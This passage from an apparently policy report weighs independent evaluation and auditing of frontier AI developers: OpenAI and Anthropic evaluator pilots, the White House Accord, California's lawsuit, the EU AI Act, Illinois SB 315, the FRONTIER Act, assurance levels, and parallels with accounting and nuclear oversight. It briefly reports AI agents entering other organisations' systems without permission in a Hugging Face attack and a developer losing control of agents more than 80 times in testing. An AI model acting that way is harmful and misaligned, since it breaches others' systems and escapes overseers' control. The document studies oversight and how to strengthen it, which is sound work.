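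Mowshowitz is more positive than most critics. He was glad that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations when, in his view, nobody was forcing it to. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. In the accord, OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The omission looked to him like a retreat, although he hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman described.

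Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator. Some differences are sensible, since Transluce needs records of OpenAI's tests and Goodfire needs access to models' internals. It is harder to see why an evaluator's right to publish results about an unreleased model should depend on its area of research.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered the criticism by saying that the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not yet on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

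This last reply is only partly convincing. The industry had not agreed on a standard, but the Forum's letter, METR's proposal and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had all appeared before the pilots began. OpenAI could have adopted one of these proposals or explained which parts it considered unworkable.

A better defence is that these are pilots. OpenAI had not run a programme like this before, and neither side could know in advance which safeguards would be useless and which records would matter. Starting small also limits the damage from a leak. The evaluators accepted the terms for similar reasons. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, though EconoTimes reports that Apollo had also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027,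 with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

### How the arrangements measure up

These verdicts concern the terms and conduct that Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators had made public by early December 2026.

| Condition | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly met | Partly met by METR, unmet by Faculty |
| Access | Partly met | Partly met |
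| Right to publish | Partly met | Partly met |
| Channels for criticism | Partly met | Partly met |
| Response to criticism | Unmet so far | Partly met |
| Equal treatment of rivals | Unmet | Unmet |
| Enforcement | Unmet | Unmet |

METR and Transluce do best on independence because neither takes a fee from the developer, though both rely on it for computing power. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which is reasonable for people who will work with unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejects and the reasons it gives.

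Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that the company it studies might one day make them very rich. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the other three evaluators provide better evidence of whether those models can be trusted.

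Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the condition on access, because it told its staff to cooperate with METR by default and listed the exceptions. OpenAI's evaluators have access only to approved people and material. OpenAI is still giving outsiders more access than they usually had when they tested finished models. Apollo can use relevant code, query intermediate versions of a model and compare its reasoning with the rewards it received in training, which are the most direct evidence of what the model had an incentive to do.

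Evaluators at OpenAI have only a partial right to publish, because the company can remove evidence from their reports even though it does not control the conclusions. The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is more serious. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. If Transluce found a dangerous tendency in a similar model, it could not publish the finding. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* would be zero for that fault, however likely Transluce was to find it. It is also unclear from Transluce's announcement whether the restriction ends if OpenAI later releases the model.

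Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so the directors would at least learn of such a fault. Transluce can also raise disagreements about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and then with the committee. This is a good channel for an evaluator's own complaints, but the channels for employees are much weaker. Staff who want to warn Apollo about something may have to let OpenAI know first, which would take some courage so soon after the October dismissals. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations, which could protect an employee whom OpenAI wrongly accuses of leaking but will probably make others more guarded.

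It is too early to know how OpenAI will respond to the evaluators' findings, but Transluce's published terms do not require a response. In its September principles, Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. When Meinke complained about the scope, Chen described the access in general terms without correcting a specific error. Anthropic has a somewhat better record because it has revised risk reports after METR's reviews and publicly defended its November redactions. It did both voluntarily, and METR still has objections that Anthropic has not publicly answered.

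The arrangements don't yet allow readers to compare the two developers. METR's autumn report on Anthropic was about the pace of research, while its first assessment at OpenAI is about misbehaviour in a training run. If Anthropic looked worse, it might be because METR had asked it a harder question. METR now works inside both companies, so it could ask both the same questions in a later round, but it would need similar access at each and similar rules on what it could publish.

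Neither company's arrangement includes a means of enforcement, since each company decided whom to admit and on what terms. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to the board's committee and tell the public, but it cannot make OpenAI hand over the records.

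## Who sets and enforces the conditions

The conditions for outside testing could come from a voluntary pledge, a professional standard, a statute or a government that does the testing itself. These sources differ mainly in what happens when a developer breaks the conditions.

| Source of the terms | What happens if a developer breaks them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Critics complain, and some staff or customers may leave | The developer can reinterpret or withdraw the pledge |
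| Professional standard | Evaluators can refuse the work or report the breach | The developer can hire a less strict evaluator |
| Statute | A court can fine the developer or order it to comply | Legislators must define the duty before they know which tests will matter |
| Government testing | Officials can demand access or restrict the model, if the law lets them | The results depend on officials' skill and on politics |

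A professional standard such as AEF-1 binds the evaluators who adopt it, but developers can ignore it. Evaluators are scarce, so developers would struggle to replace them if they all refused poor terms. But an evaluator that accepted those terms would get the work and probably be invited back.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and only a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its commitments. Each company agreed to have:

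- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

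The clause on outside evaluators lets the developer decide what counts as good enough. A monitoring system intended to catch half of all harmful actions is operating as intended if it catches half. The Accord also doesn't define independence, guarantee any particular access or give evaluators a right to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. OpenAI's November pilots satisfy these terms, but a short annual visit from a consultancy friendly to the developer might also satisfy them.

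Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Accord still improves on the separate promises that Amodei and Altman made earlier that month, because six companies agreed to the same text on the same day. A developer that admits evaluators therefore has less reason to fear that its rivals have promised nothing.

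### California's suit against OpenAI

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face a lawsuit if the promise misled the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

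OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also cited its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The reported claims concern OpenAI's conduct and its statements about safety, not its agreements with evaluators. But the argument about misleading statements could also apply to a company that advertised "editorial independence" for its evaluators and then blocked their reports. A court would first have to decide that the promise was definite enough to mislead someone. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises vague, and evaluators to insist on precise ones.

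The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works, either of which could cost it far more.

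Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. METR and Redwood Research had no subpoena power when they asked OpenAI for more transcripts. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. If that is right, an evaluator who had inspected the environment in June might have prevented the attack.

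### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign must appoint qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any.

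Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't have to sign the Code. Meta declined in 2025 and can try to show compliance in another way.

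Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the leading developers. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, makes them retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In most other respects the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither of those requires an annual independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). They mainly make developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators.

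| Law | Duty on outside evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories to the Code need outside evaluations, with exceptions | Developer | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how the developer uses outsiders | Developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of how the developer uses outsiders | Developer | January 2027 |
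| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Developer | January 2027, with most operational duties by 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), which puts the threshold for a "large" developer at more than $500 million in revenue. All four laws leave the choice of evaluator to the developer, unlike the Gujarat reforms, which took that choice away from the party being evaluated.

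Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois requirement as a "compliance" audit. Its scope is narrow, since much of what the auditor checks is whether the developer followed its own published framework. A developer that promises ten specific tests and runs nine could fail, while one that promises to test "where appropriate" and runs two could pass. The audit therefore rewards vague promises unless the law also sets minimum contents for the framework.

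California legislators have also proposed regulating the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Such a certificate would be valuable, so developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of their misconduct.

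### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would go beyond checking whether developers keep their own promises. It divides developers by size, based on their previous three years, and would require an annual compliance audit for those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The developer could choose and pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. These rules would not stop a developer from hiring an auditor partly owned by a rival, which is one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

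Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and a new federal regulator at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to disclose in the report any significant limits on its access.

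A developer that breaks these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For a developer that only just meets the $5 billion threshold, and so earns about $1.7 billion a year, a year-long violation could cost about a fifth of its annual revenue. For one earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be less than 1% of revenue.

The bill's power over verifiers is more original. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to search thoroughly and report what they found, even if it annoyed the client. They might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

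The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is a harder problem. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier would have to weigh better medicines and software against a small chance of mass death, and competent verifiers could easily disagree. The developer would choose the verifier, so it could pick an optimistic one. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing rules on how to compare benefits and risks.

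According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

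The bill is far from becoming law. By early September it had only gone to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, a Democrat, has since been rewriting it and that Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to the changes. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers and can introduce a new version.

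The main dispute is about state law. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, and Trahan's summary lists Illinois' law among its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under an outline she released on 19 November. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

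### Testing by governments

Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI do this by agreement with developers, so a developer unhappy with one test can decline the next. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system for government scrutiny of models before release, but it is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access by law.

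However, government policy can change quickly. Crowell & Moring describe the September Accord, which emphasises "self-policing", as a move in the opposite direction from the June order less than four months earlier. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so American policy may soon change again. A testing institute whose mandate and budget are set by law would be less vulnerable to such changes than one that relies on executive orders.

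### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need to know how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whoever enforces the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. They differ from the Access Levels described earlier, which record what an evaluator received.

| Level | What the audit involves | What a reader can conclude |
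|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the developer | A particular system probably has certain properties, if the developer's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements and a broader look at the company | The company's main risks are probably as described, though some evidence still depends on its word |
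| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, and coverage of the company's relevant systems and procedures | The conclusion holds for the company as a whole, with little dependence on its word |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | The conclusion would hold even if the developer had tried to mislead the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

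In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators checked how complete OpenAI's data were by tracing messages to specific actions. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a dishonest company could in theory have removed the same events from both. To rule that out, auditors would need records that the developer could not alter without leaving a trace.

The proposal also sets a condition under which findings expire. If an auditor approves a monitoring system and the developer then replaces it, the approval should lapse automatically. A yearly certificate, by contrast, could stay on a company's website for months after it stopped being true.

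Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to keep the auditors honest. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which such a body would oversee, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

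### Lessons from financial auditing

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Until then, American auditors had mainly reviewed one another. A listed company still pays its auditor, but a committee of its directors must now hire the auditor. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, rechecks the evidence behind some of their audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

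There is reasonable evidence that inspection helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, while others, such as China's at the time, did not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less clean than the Gujarat experiment.

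Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used the gradual introduction of the new oversight of auditors to test whether investors responded to it. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the oversight, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Outside testing of AI is meant to have a similar effect, although investors' confidence does not itself prove that the accounts were more accurate.

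Inspection has not made auditing reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct.

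The PCAOB also gives firms a reason to respond to criticism. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. An AI oversight body could do the same with weaknesses in an evaluator's methods. This would be a poor rule for dangerous faults in a model already in use, because users need a warning sooner.

An AI oversight body would have fewer standards for judging evaluators than the PCAOB has for judging auditors. Accountants have detailed rules on how to value a loan or record a sale, so an inspector can often show that an auditor made a mistake. Evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is likely to deceive people. The body could still check whether an evaluator ran the tests it described, kept its records and disclosed its ties to the developer.

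### Lessons from nuclear power

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are a closer parallel to embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations them at every operating plant, where they walk around the site, read its records and watch the staff at work. The industry pays most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but a plant can't choose or remove its inspectors, and the NRC can order the plant to shut down. METR's team at Anthropic can examine some of the same kinds of evidence from inside the company, but it has none of the NRC's authority.

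The industry also inspects itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other plants, to review each plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers can be candid, but it gives each plant a rating that affects its insurance costs.

The two systems support each other. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting adequate changes. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that the managers' recovery plan was not good enough, and the top executives soon left. The owner took INPO much more seriously once the regulator had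 stopped the plant from earning money.

On-site inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years despite the resident inspectors. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced a decision to let the plant run for several more weeks before checking for the problem. So even a regulator that can't lose its access may give too much weight to the interests of the company it oversees.

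Peer review would be harder to copy in AI. When INPO began, most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they could share good practice without losing customers. They also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers face a similar shared risk, but they compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model. Reviewers from an organisation like METR could do the reviews instead, and a regulator could act on their findings.

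### Objections to mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues list among the main dangers that audits would become box-ticking exercises. Compliance audits are especially vulnerable, because auditors can easily confirm that a document exists and a committee met. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and remove those whose work proved inadequate, rather than prescribe a fixed test.

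Developers would choose their own verifiers, so competition could just as easily reward those who are cheap and undemanding. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the regulator noticed bad work. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years without any of them causing one. The regulator should therefore do what the PCAOB does and re-examine a sample of finished assessments without waiting for a disaster.

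Another objection is that audits would entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford them. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An audit costing $10 million a year, about the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate for a pooled fund, would take 3% of the annual AI spending of a developer at the $1 billion threshold and 0.3% at the $10 billion threshold. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, but a developer that spends $1 billion on AI in three years is not a small start-up, and one that spends less would need no audit.

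Companies also worry about having to satisfy different auditors in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it shows little about the cost of audits, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Since Illinois, California and New York use similar definitions and thresholds, they could reduce duplication by accepting the same audit.

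The shortage of evaluators is a more immediate problem. Suppose the FRONTIER Act covered ten developers, four of them in the largest category. Each year, they would need ten compliance audits and at least eight verification reports. If each audit or report took six people three months, the work would occupy 27 people full-time. Even a small field could supply that many, but the same specialists also test models before release, investigate incidents and work inside developers. Some would also have ties to the companies that needed an audit.

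The bill allows for this shortage. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the regulator had licensed one that could take on a client, and verifiers could subcontract specialised work. The US Government Accountability Office would report each year on the supply of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

The EU Code excuses a developer from external evaluation if it has searched for qualified evaluators without success. That is reasonable if every evaluator is busy, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time or wanted too much control over the report. Regulators should ask to see the terms it offered before accepting the excuse.
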